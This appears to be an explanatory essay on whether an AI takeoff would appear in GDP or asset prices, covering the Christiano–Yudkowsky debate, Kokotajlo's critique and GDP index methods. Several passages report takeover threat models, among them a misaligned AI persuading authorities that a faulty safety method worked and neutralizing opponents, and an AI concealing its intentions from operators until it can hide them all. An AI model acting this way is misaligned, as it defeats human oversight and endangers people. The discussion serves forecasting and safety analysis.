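# Whether a fast or slow AI takeoff would show up in GDP or asset prices

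## What a takeoff is, and what GDP and market value measure

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from useful to far more capable than people across most kinds of work. Forecasters have argued for years about how long it would last, and many define its speed by economic growth. They call a takeoff slow if world output picks up over several years, and fast if output jumps with little warning. Others watch the share prices of AI companies, because investors would presumably bid them up once they saw a takeoff coming. Both approaches assume that such a large change would show up in published figures.

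The meanings of "fast" and "slow" takeoff have changed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days, according to Kokotajlo's page for the research group AI Impacts. In later debate, a fast takeoff usually means one that takes months or less, and a slow takeoff means one that takes years, with large visible effects along the way. A slow takeoff in this later sense could still be faster than any economic change on record.

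### Capabilities and their effects

Tom Davidson, a researcher who works on AI and economic growth, distinguishes two takeoff speeds in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves as AI systems collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. For the economy, Davidson sets "significant" at about $5 trillion a year added to global GDP. "Transformative" means at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate.

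He mainly measures capabilities by the cognitive tasks AI could readily automate, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He then counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of that total and AI that could readily automate all of it. A task counts as readily automatable only if the engineering and reorganisation needed would be profitable and an organisation that made them a priority could finish within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Nobody has to have adopted the AI, so capabilities could in principle go from 20% to 100% while most offices carried on as before.

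The effects depend on adoption, so capabilities and impact can take off at different speeds. A fast capabilities takeoff produces a slow impact takeoff if regulation and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of most of the economy and these obstacles ease only over decades. A slow capabilities takeoff can produce a fast impact takeoff if more advanced systems spread more quickly than their predecessors did, because the effects of several generations of AI then arrive close together. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation blocks nearly all economic use of AI until a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, takes power by force.

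The short forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes a milder version of the same gap. If governments keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine, people might have very strong AI tools without becoming much richer. Defining a slow takeoff by GDP leaves no name for that situation, even though people could still use the tools for other things, such as AI safety research.

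Davidson thinks the speed of impact probably matters more than the speed of capabilities, but is harder to forecast because more things influence it. Either way, a faster takeoff leaves less time to notice clear evidence of danger and to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It also leaves less time for the technology to spread beyond whoever develops it first.

### Definitions by economic growth

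The best-known economic test comes from *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Under this test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano adds that the same should hold at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

Output that doubles in *T* years at a steady pace grows by 2^(1/*T*) − 1 a year. That is about 9% a year for an eight-year doubling, 19% for a four-year doubling, 41% for a two-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 (Davidson, 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*), doubling every 20 to 30 years. Even the "slow" branch of Christiano's test therefore requires growth at about six times that rate for four years.

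Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a somewhat worse version of AGI (AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a person can) would be easier to build and have almost as large an effect. He therefore expects the most powerful systems to arrive in a world that weaker ones have already transformed. The opposing view is that the world will look much as it did in 2018 until someone is about to gain a decisive advantage. The doubling test distinguishes between these two views.

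Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the second view, responded to Christiano's essay in a chat log published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within a few days counted as a one-year doubling. He mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. In that case, Christiano's test would classify the takeoff correctly, but nobody would be alive to see the result. Yudkowsky also disputed Christiano's remark that a slow takeoff means a larger effect on the world sooner. He replied that the effect comes sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but that people who expect slow takeoffs usually expect the large effects at a later date.

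A takeoff that passes the test may still not look gradual. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year and human output stays fixed at 100, output grows as follows.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
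|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output first doubles within a single year in year 5. Over the previous four years it grows by a factor of 1.98, and any ordinary growth in human output lifts that factor past 2, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Yet at the end of year 1, just three years before the economy begins to double annually, an observer would have seen unremarkable growth of 2.4%.

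In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson turned the test into a sliding scale based on the ratio of each doubling time of world output to the next. If successive doublings took 24 years, 8 years, 2 years and 1 year, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He called a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. His best guess was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by a series slightly below 2, though he put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

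In the data Davidson uses, every doubling of world output since 1913 has a ratio below 2. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913, a period that includes the Industrial Revolution, have ratios between 2 and about 3. Kokotajlo looked for periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over an interval four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates of output that far back are very rough. Still, the Industrial Revolution counts as slow by this standard, and a fast takeoff would have no precedent in the last five thousand years.

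Ratios are hard to picture, so Davidson also uses the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%. He chose 5% because it is well above the recent rate. World growth last exceeded 5% in a single year in 2006, and the five-year average last exceeded it in 1974. He expects that people would be struggling to keep up at 20%. In the table above, the rise from 5% to 20% takes a little over a year.

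Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential 2020 forecast of AI timelines, defined transformative AI as AI systems capable of causing a tenfold acceleration in economic growth (Future of Life Institute, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*). The factor of ten comes from the Industrial Revolution, over which world growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year to roughly 1%. From today's base, a tenfold acceleration means growth of 20% to 30% a year, and the lower end almost exactly matches Christiano's four-year doubling. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker where Cotra and Davidson both worked, defined the term more broadly, by a transition at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, without specifying a growth rate.

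Cotra's definition counts the growth that software is "capable of" causing, meaning the growth it would cause if people used it everywhere it was profitable to do so. Transformative AI could therefore exist while the world economy kept growing at 3%, and an unchanged growth rate would not by itself refute a claim that it had arrived. Christiano's test counts only output actually produced. Kokotajlo has objected to both uses of growth, arguing that the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out, may come before growth changes.

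### What GDP measures

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product is the GDP of all countries added together. GDP measures both total income and total spending, because what buyers spend becomes someone's income, according to Macmillan's chapter summary for Gregory Mankiw's economics textbook. Davidson therefore writes gross world product as population multiplied by average income.

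GDP counts only final goods and services, so it does not separately count intermediate inputs, which are things one industry sells to another to be used up in production. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, includes these sales in a wider total called gross output. When a law firm pays for an AI service to draft its contracts, the payment enters GDP only as part of what the firm's clients pay for legal advice.

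Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices. Real GDP removes changes in price, so it rises only when people produce more. For example, an economy that makes only bread bakes 100 loaves in the first year and sells them at $2 each, for a nominal GDP of $200. In the second year it bakes 110 and sells them at $2.20, for a nominal GDP of $242, which is growth of 21%. At first-year prices, the second year's bread is worth $220, so real GDP has grown by 10%. Dividing the second year's nominal GDP by its real GDP ($242 / $220) gives a deflator of 1.10. The deflator is the price index that converts nominal spending into real quantities.

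Christiano's test only makes sense for real output, since inflation of 19% a year would double nominal GDP in four years even if output did not grow. Statisticians cannot count all of a modern economy's output directly, so for much of it they divide spending by an estimate of how prices have changed. Any error in the price estimate therefore distorts the measured growth rate. If spending on a service rises by 5% and statisticians judge that its price rose by 2%, they record real growth of about 3%. If they judge instead that its price fell by 10%, they record real growth of about 17%.

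Quality improvements make that judgement harder. Davidson points out that world output can double because people make twice as many things or because the same number of things become twice as valuable. Statisticians capture the second kind through quality adjustment, which treats a better product at an unchanged price as a fall in price. They also have to combine price changes across thousands of products, and the choice of formula matters most when some prices collapse and others hardly move.

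### What market value measures

A company's market value, or market capitalization, is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Buyers of shares are paying for a claim on the company's future profits. They mark down distant profits by a discount rate, an annual percentage that reflects the wait and the risk. At a discount rate of 5%, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth about $61 today, and at 10%, about $39. A rise in the discount rate can therefore cut a company's market value by a third or more even if everyone's forecast of its profits stays the same.

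GDP measures past production, and statistical agencies publish it after a delay. Share prices respond to news within seconds and depend on what investors expect over decades, so they are more likely to give early warning of a takeoff, if investors see it coming. But they cover much less than GDP, because shareholders own only the profits. A company may change the whole economy and still be worth little on the stock market if rivals force its prices down to its costs. Most of the gain then goes to its customers as consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay.

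### How the signal can fail

GDP and market value can each fail as a signal of takeoff by changing too late, too little or not at all, or for some other reason.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson concedes that economic measures are lagging indicators of AI capabilities and warns that economic signs may appear only long after someone has developed dangerous capabilities. Share prices can also lag if investors do not believe in a takeoff until its effects appear in company accounts.

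GDP can also grow little while AI capabilities grow enormously. In Davidson's growth model, physical capital limits how much cognitive labour can add to output. If machines, buildings and technology are held fixed, raising the supply of cognitive labour to infinity increases GDP only about fourfold. A tenfold increase in the number of AGIs, from 100 billion to a trillion, might raise output by much less than a factor of two. Some large changes barely affect measured output at all. A commenter on *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* gave the example of computers replacing typists, which GDP did not track, and asked which measure would have shown it. An output statistic was unlikely to show the change because the letters were still being typed.

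GDP growth and share prices can rise for reasons other than an AI takeoff. Davidson attributes an acceleration of growth to AI because he expects growth to hold steady or slow without AI or some other rare breakthrough, such as radical biotechnology. He also excludes recovery from a war or disaster, when growth can exceed 5% without new technology. Share prices rise when the discount rate falls, even when nobody expects higher profits. A boom in data-centre construction raises GDP in the year the construction happens, whether or not the computers ever do anything useful.

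## Whether GDP would accelerate before the decisive events

GDP can warn people about a takeoff only if growth rises while they can still do something about it. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that growth may rise years too late. In a later review of the post, he said the point of no return would more likely than not come first. Paul Christiano, whose doubling test Kokotajlo criticized, expects growth to rise first.

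### Two effects of the same cause

Kokotajlo thinks better AI would be the cause of an acceleration in gross world product, because he sees nothing else likely to cause one within twenty years, including space mining, fusion power and 3D printing. Using growth to predict AI would therefore be like using global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn. Better AI would also be the cause of any point of no return that AI brings about.

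The two effects may require different abilities, and each may follow its ability after a different delay. Let *C* be the date when AI gains the relevant ability and *L* the delay before the effect. The point of no return comes before the acceleration if

*C*(control) + *L*(control) < *C*(growth) + *L*(growth).

Suppose that AI able to accelerate growth appears at the start of 2030 and takes four years to spread, so that growth rises at the start of 2034. AI able to take control appears at the start of 2032 but needs only six months to do so. The point of no return then comes in mid-2032, a year and a half before growth rises, even though the economically useful AI appeared first.

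Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects GDP growth to accelerate at the same time as the point of no return has to show that the abilities behind the two events are closely related and that the delays are similar. By an acceleration he means a noticeably higher growth rate, such as 9% a year or more. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the dates coincide but no reason to think that either comes first, and he concedes that the point of no return could come years after growth rises. To argue that it would come before, he relies on a list of scenarios.

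### Losing control in an ordinary economy

Some of the scenarios in Kokotajlo's post depend on the price of AI. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive AI systems, which become cheaper as computing costs fall and algorithms improve. To accelerate the whole economy, AI would probably have to do many jobs for less than people charge. A system that costs a million dollars a day is too expensive for that, but a political faction could afford to use one as its chief strategist.

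Political and military events can move faster than a new technology spreads through the economy. A company with a new robot has to test it, build factories and compete with established firms that paid for their plants long ago. Kokotajlo cites Hernán Cortés's conquest of Mexico, which took two years, but admits that many wars last longer.

Rather than conquer anything, a misaligned AI might only need governments to keep ignoring its opponents, whom Kokotajlo described in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers writing blog posts. If its developers had used a faulty safety method, the AI would only have to help persuade the authorities that the method had worked, and many respected people would presumably already be saying so. A company or government project that dismissed the risks could do similar damage by using ordinary AI tools to win the argument.

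Other scenarios involve no takeover. AI persuasion tools could damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer solve AI safety and governance problems. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep their best AI research off the market, so growth would stay ordinary. Causing a catastrophe might also be easier than accelerating world growth. Kokotajlo claims that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could accelerate growth.

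The scenario he calls a "sonic boom" in research tools depends most directly on slow adoption. Researchers use AI to build better research tools, which help them build better AI. By the time one generation of technology has spread widely enough to push world growth above 3%, developers have built several later generations, and one of these could quickly bring about the point of no return.

Kokotajlo points out that each additional scenario makes it more likely that at least one will happen. But he does not estimate how likely any of them is, and a long list of unlikely scenarios could still have a small combined probability. His argument shows that an ordinary growth rate is weak evidence of safety, but it gives much less support to his later judgement that the point of no return will probably come before GDP accelerates.

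### Five other marks of a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo also objects to measuring takeoff speed by growth, and he describes two cases in which that measure gives the wrong answer.

In one scenario, AI products take several years to spread. By the time there is an AGI that could cause a point of no return, weaker systems have earned large profits, smaller failures have served as warnings, and everyone is alarmed. People living through this would call the takeoff slow, but the AGI neutralizes its opponents before the earlier inventions have spread far enough to affect world output. Annual growth then rises from 3% to 300% without an intermediate period of 30% growth.

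In the other, a government requisitions the country's largest computing centres, and a leading company uses them to build a human-level AGI with little warning. The AGI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, far too much to replace ordinary workers, but it is clever enough to neutralize its opponents. Afterwards, the high cost and a shortage of computing power limit economic growth, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test.

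Kokotajlo would instead ask about conditions in what he calls the crucial period, the time leading up to the first major potential point of no return. A takeoff is slower to the extent that the following hold:

- Smaller AI failures happen first, and people can learn from them.
- The AI systems that matter differ from one another and are not all copies of one trained model.
- Many more people are worried about the risks of AI.
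- Many projects share the leading capabilities.
- The world has already become strange, with new technologies and rapid events changing the strategic situation.

These conditions are closer to what people who worry about takeoff speed want to know than output is. They are also hard to score, because two forecasters could disagree about whether the world had become strange enough. Kokotajlo accepts this drawback and says he would rather struggle to make the right definition precise than settle for a precise definition of the wrong thing. When readers proposed adding how surprised the main actors were and how well they cooperated, he agreed that his list was incomplete. When another reader asked about shares in companies such as Google, he thought they were a significantly better metric than world GDP, though some of the same objections applied.

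A comment on *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, a forum discussion of the economist Eli Dourado's doubts about AI's economic effects, distinguishes AI's capabilities from its economic impact. It argues that people who find that AI has little effect on the economy should expect a slow takeoff without economic effects, and that this finding is not evidence that capabilities will jump.

### The European empires as a precedent

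Kokotajlo uses European expansion as a historical example. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the world's oceans from ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. World output was apparently still on its trend since antiquity. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. In his reading, people outside Europe had passed their point of no return before growth changed. Christiano had described a slow takeoff as "Like the Industrial Revolution, but 10x-100x faster", and Kokotajlo replied that such a takeoff should also include the conquests that came before the growth.

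Christiano disputed the dates, arguing that Europe's growth was already extraordinary by 1700. He cited estimates of population, a rough guide to total output before industrialization. The table gives average growth per year.

| Period | United Kingdom | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

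Britain was growing unusually fast by historical standards even before 1500, though these rates look tiny to a modern reader. Growth of 0.14% a year, sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, would have multiplied the population by more than 4,000, whereas standard estimates put the increase at around 50-fold. Others in the discussion were less impressed, because northern Europe was poor in the year 1000 and had room to catch up with China.

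Kokotajlo replied with a series for world output in which growth averaged 0.12% a year from 1600 to 1650 and 0.40% from 1650 to 1700. He argued that an observer could have recognized a new pattern only at the end of that period, when the conquests had already happened. Christiano then gave a modern equivalent, in which US output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven. A cautious observer would not conclude that the economy had entered a new phase until the end of the seven years, although the world would have become visibly strange before then. Christiano was not sure that the two disagreed if Kokotajlo found this scenario typical.

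Kokotajlo came to think that the Industrial Revolution gave less support to a large gap between growth and the point of no return than he had believed. He also accepted that output in the leading countries is a better guide than gross world product, since growth would presumably accelerate in a few countries first. The precedent is also weak as a test of GDP because nobody compiled national accounts in 1700. The figures on both sides are modern reconstructions, and people at the time had no growth statistics in which to see a warning.

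### Why Christiano expects growth to rise first

Christiano's main reason is commercial. In the 2018 essay that he and Yudkowsky discuss, he argued that if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have spent half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to an AI that improves itself. If the final system could reach overwhelming power in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and that earlier system would have been the decisive one.

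Christiano also thinks the delay before deployment will shrink. He reasons that current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast, so the systems in between should take an intermediate time. When Kokotajlo discussed the 2020 post with him, Christiano gave examples of AI products with much shorter development cycles than earlier products. With shorter cycles, companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but did not significantly change his mind.

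In the inequality above, the commercial argument implies an earlier *C*(growth), and the deployment argument implies a shorter *L*(growth). Neither implies that an AI would need longer to take control. Christiano's order therefore depends on useful AI arriving well before dangerous AI and spreading quickly.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky disputes the assumption that a slightly worse AI has a slightly smaller effect. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 further neutrons on average, but keeps growing if each produces 1.001. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have, but far less than a tenth of the effect on the environment. Incentives can also produce a jump. An AI that could hide only 95% of its intentions from its operators would behave well to avoid discovery, but might act on them once it could hide them all.

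Christiano replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so he expects its usefulness to rise smoothly. He still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate.

### What each side predicted about GDP

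In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until the world ended, because he thought world output stays smooth even when some of its inputs change suddenly. His main explanation was regulation. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would achieve little. If governments cared enough about doubling GDP, they could already open their borders and let people build houses. Since they do neither, he expected them to forbid AI systems to build houses too. The company that ended the world might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved it.

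Christiano thought some countries would allow some uses of AI. He said it could help people build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He also thought adoption could happen without involving very many people. He estimated that Google was then about 1% of the US economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to perhaps 10% to 20% of it.

Before the decisive events, he expected Google to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. He also expected a huge expansion of chip production and speculative rises in the market value of AI companies, which would pay for still more research. Yudkowsky agreed that such spending could raise world GDP by hundreds of billions of dollars a year, well under 1% of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. But Yudkowsky was less impressed by market values, since Tesla and Bitcoin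 had soared without much effect on housing or steel.

Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year "before doom". Christiano thought this very likely, though perhaps too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve, but he could imagine it happening if somebody used an advanced language model to flood Twitter with persuasive support for building more houses. He wanted the bet to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He said his view did not strictly rule out 10% growth from AI, but he would accept such growth as a sign that Christiano's forecast was coming true if it clearly came from AI that had spread everywhere.

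The bet was flawed because Christiano could collect as soon as growth reached 10%, while Yudkowsky could not win until the world ended. A year of ordinary growth would not settle it, since both expected many such years.

Ordinary growth is evidence against combining Christiano's view with a short forecast. Kokotajlo argued that if human-level AGI arrives in 2030, Christiano's view implies that the world economy should double over 2025 to 2028 and again during 2029, with growth starting to accelerate even earlier. When he wrote this in the early 2020s, he saw no sign of acceleration. Christiano and Cotra responded mainly by expecting AGI later, while Kokotajlo mainly concluded that the takeoff would be fast. A flat growth rate can therefore support either conclusion, depending on which assumption a forecaster is more willing to give up.

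One participant in these debates illustrated the practical consequences by imagining a company with a new AI system that outside researchers suspect is deceptive and capable of taking over the world. The company's staff answer that a sudden leap is very unlikely because AI has not yet produced massive profits, and they release the system. If Yudkowsky is right about GDP, the lack of massive profits should not have reassured them, because those profits would not have come before the leap anyway.

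### From the laboratory to the wider economy

A new AI ability passes through several stages before it affects GDP, and its developers are usually the first to use it. An AI laboratory can immediately use an improved model to help develop the next one, without finding a customer. Statisticians generally value a company's own research by what it costs, so if the same spending buys twice as much progress, measured output may not change.

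By 2026 AI laboratories were reporting rapid automation of their own work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its AI system Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026), which it described as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities.

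These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic's 26% is based on ratings by its own models. Writing most of the code is also much less than doing most of the research. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

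Even with these reservations, the figures are relevant to the 2021 debate. Christiano predicted that AI would automate AI research gradually. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world. A rise from under 1% to 26% over six months is fast, but it passes through intermediate levels, as Christiano expected. It does not show that he is right about GDP, because a laboratory can automate its research without anyone else changing how they work.

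Next, developers have to test a system, make it reliable and find enough computing power to serve customers before they can release it. Prototypes can therefore be far ahead of anything on sale, as Yudkowsky expected. A similar gap appears later in the process, when people use AI to write software. In work MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

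After a product is released, companies have to adopt it. They may need approval from regulators or from their own lawyers and security staff, and many wait to see whether it works for others. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

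Part of the explanation may be that companies have to reorganize before a new technology pays off. Economists have found this pattern with earlier general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, about four decades after the first power stations opened.

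During the reorganization, measured productivity can fall. For example, a firm with 100 employees might sell $20 million of services a year. If it buys AI tools and moves ten employees from serving customers to redesigning the work, its sales might fall to $18 million. Measured output per employee would drop by 10%, even though the ten employees had produced valuable new procedures and better-organized data, because the accounts mostly do not record these as investment. If the same 100 employees sold $26 million of services two years later, measured productivity would be 30% above where it started. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this dip and rise the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph.

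If many firms reorganize at the same time, a powerful technology could at first slow GDP growth. An observer waiting for an acceleration would then mistake the slowdown for evidence against a takeoff. It is uncertain how far this applies to advanced AI. A system that could join a company much as a remote employee does would require less reorganization than the electric motor did, and AI could do some of the redesign itself. That would favour Christiano's expectation of quick deployment. But approval, construction and competition with established firms could still take years.

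### When the statistics would show it

A rise in output would show up in GDP figures only after a delay. In a normal year, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter ends, and a second and third estimate at monthly intervals after that. Each autumn it also revises several years of figures. The first estimate relies on incomplete data, especially for the last month of the quarter, and the Bureau fills the gaps partly by extending recent trends.

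Suppose that the growth rate of the US economy jumps from 2% to 30% a year on 1 March and stays there. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports growth from one quarter's average output to the next, expressed as an annual rate. The first-quarter average would include two months of growth at the old 2% rate and one month in which output had only begun to climb faster. If output rises smoothly from 1 March and the estimates are accurate, the headline figures would be as follows:

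| First estimate published | Quarter covered | Annualized growth |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | January–March | 3.4% |
| Late July | April–June | 23% |
| Late October | July–September | 30% |

The 3.4% figure starts from growth of about 0.5% a quarter, or 2% a year. Output in March averages about 1% higher than it would have been without the jump, and because March is a third of the quarter, this adds about 0.3%. The total is slightly over 0.8%, or 3.4% at an annual rate. If the whole increase came at the start of March, the figure would be 4.8%. A careful reader in late April would therefore see growth of roughly 3% to 5%, which is good for a quarter but not unusual.

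The Bureau's actual estimate might be even lower, because it would miss some of the jump if it had to fill in part of March from the earlier trend. The May and June releases could correct this, but they would still cover a quarter in which the new growth rate had applied for only one month. Revisions also make small changes harder to detect, since the first estimate has differed from the latest one by more than a percentage point on average.

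The first clear figure arrives in late July, five months after the jump, when output is already about 12% higher than on 1 March. People might still argue about what it means. US GDP grew at an annualized rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020 because businesses were reopening after pandemic closures. That explanation would fail without a preceding slump, but a formal test for a break in the trend might need more than one quarter of data. Year-on-year growth for the second quarter would be only about 7%. Growth for the whole calendar year would be about 11%, and estimates of gross world product usually cover whole years.

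If AI gains the relevant ability on 1 March and companies take a year to put it to use, growth jumps the following March, and the first clear figure arrives in July, 17 months after AI gained the ability. Christiano suggested in the 2021 exchange, as an illustration of how AI research might accelerate, that after AI first doubled the speed of AI research, another doubling might take six months and the next three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, the total time would be 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. No real process could continue like that indefinitely, but the acceleration would have reached its practical limits months before the Bureau published its July figure.

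The publication delay matters much less in the gradual takeoff that Christiano expects, where weaker systems are already raising output while researchers build stronger ones. If annual growth climbed from 3% to 5%, then to 10% and 20% in successive years, people would see clear evidence of faster growth before the 20% year, even with a delay of a few months.

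## How real GDP counts goods whose prices collapse

Suppose AI transforms the economy early enough to matter, and statisticians publish their figures on time. The growth rate they report still depends on how they add unlike things together. If an economy produces forty times as much AI tutoring as a year ago and 2% more of everything else, it has no obvious single growth rate. Statisticians solve this by giving each good a weight equal to its share of spending. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the rule for consumption as

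*g* = Σ *s*ᵢ*g*ᵢ

where *g*ᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good *i* and *s*ᵢ is its share of spending. If a good makes up 20% of spending, 1% more of it adds 0.2% to the total. Real GDP extends the same rule to all final goods.

The rule is exact only from one instant to the next. Over a quarter or a year, prices and spending shares change while quantities grow, so statisticians have to choose which prices to use.

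### One year, four growth rates

A Laspeyres index values the quantities of both periods at the first period's prices. A Paasche index values them at the second period's prices, and a Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two. With *p* for prices, *q* for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the two periods:

Laspeyres = Σ*p*₀*q*₁ / Σ*p*₀*q*₀

Paasche = Σ*p*₁*q*₁ / Σ*p*₁*q*₀

Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

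Chain-weighting means calculating an index for each pair of neighbouring periods and multiplying the results together, so the prices used as weights are never far out of date. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has chained Fisher indexes since 1996. Before that, it valued output at the prices of a fixed base year, and computer prices were falling so fast that the measured growth rate depended heavily on which year it picked.

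Suppose AI tutoring, sold directly to households, accounts for 1% of all spending at the start of a year. During the year its price falls by 94% and spending on it rises by 144%. People are then spending 2.44 times as much at 0.06 times the price, so they are buying 2.44 / 0.06 = 40.7 times as much tutoring. The quantity of everything else grows by 2% at constant prices. If total spending starts at 100, the indexes are:

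Laspeyres = (1 × 40.7 + 99 × 1.02) / 100 = 1.416

Paasche = (2.44 + 100.98) / (0.06 + 99) = 1.044

Fisher = √(1.416 × 1.044) = 1.216

The same quantities and prices give economic growth of 42%, 4% or 22%, depending on how output is valued. Growth is 42% if the fortyfold increase in tutoring is valued at January's price, which nobody was paying by December. It is 4% if all tutoring is valued at December's price, including the lessons people bought in January for sixteen times as much.

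The result is different if real GDP is chained quarterly. If the changes happen at a steady pace, each quarter the price of tutoring roughly halves, the quantity grows to about two and a half times its previous level, and spending rises by 25%.

| Quarter | Tutoring's share of spending at the start | Laspeyres growth | Paasche growth | Fisher growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
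| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 2.7% |

Multiplying the four Fisher figures gives growth of 8.7% for the year. Chaining every day would lower this to about 8%. The chained figure is the most defensible of the four estimates for the year because it values each addition to output at roughly the price people were paying at the time. But members of the European Union chain differently from the United States. They value each year's output at the previous year's prices (a Laspeyres calculation), so in a year like this one they could report much faster growth.

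Here a good that accounts for 1% of spending raises growth from 2% to nearly 9%, which would be easy to see in GDP. But this result depends on people spending more on the good as its price falls. If spending on tutoring had instead halved over the year, quarterly chaining would give growth of only 3.7%, even though people would still be buying eight times as much tutoring.

### Wentworth's transistors

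US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960. Yet the AI researcher John Wentworth guesses that the equivalent of a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made one at all. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least.

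He attributes this to statisticians' use of recent prices. He imagines an economy that makes three units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and brass production rises to 15 units while apple production stays the same. Output triples when measured at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but grows by a factor of only 1.36 at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50.

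Transistors are the extreme case. Wentworth supposes, without looking up the data, that their price has fallen by a factor of a trillion since 1960. At 1960 prices, the transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars. At today's prices, they are worth what the chip costs, and all the transistors of 1960 together would be worth almost nothing. A growth rate calculated at recent prices therefore mostly reflects goods that are still expensive, such as real estate.

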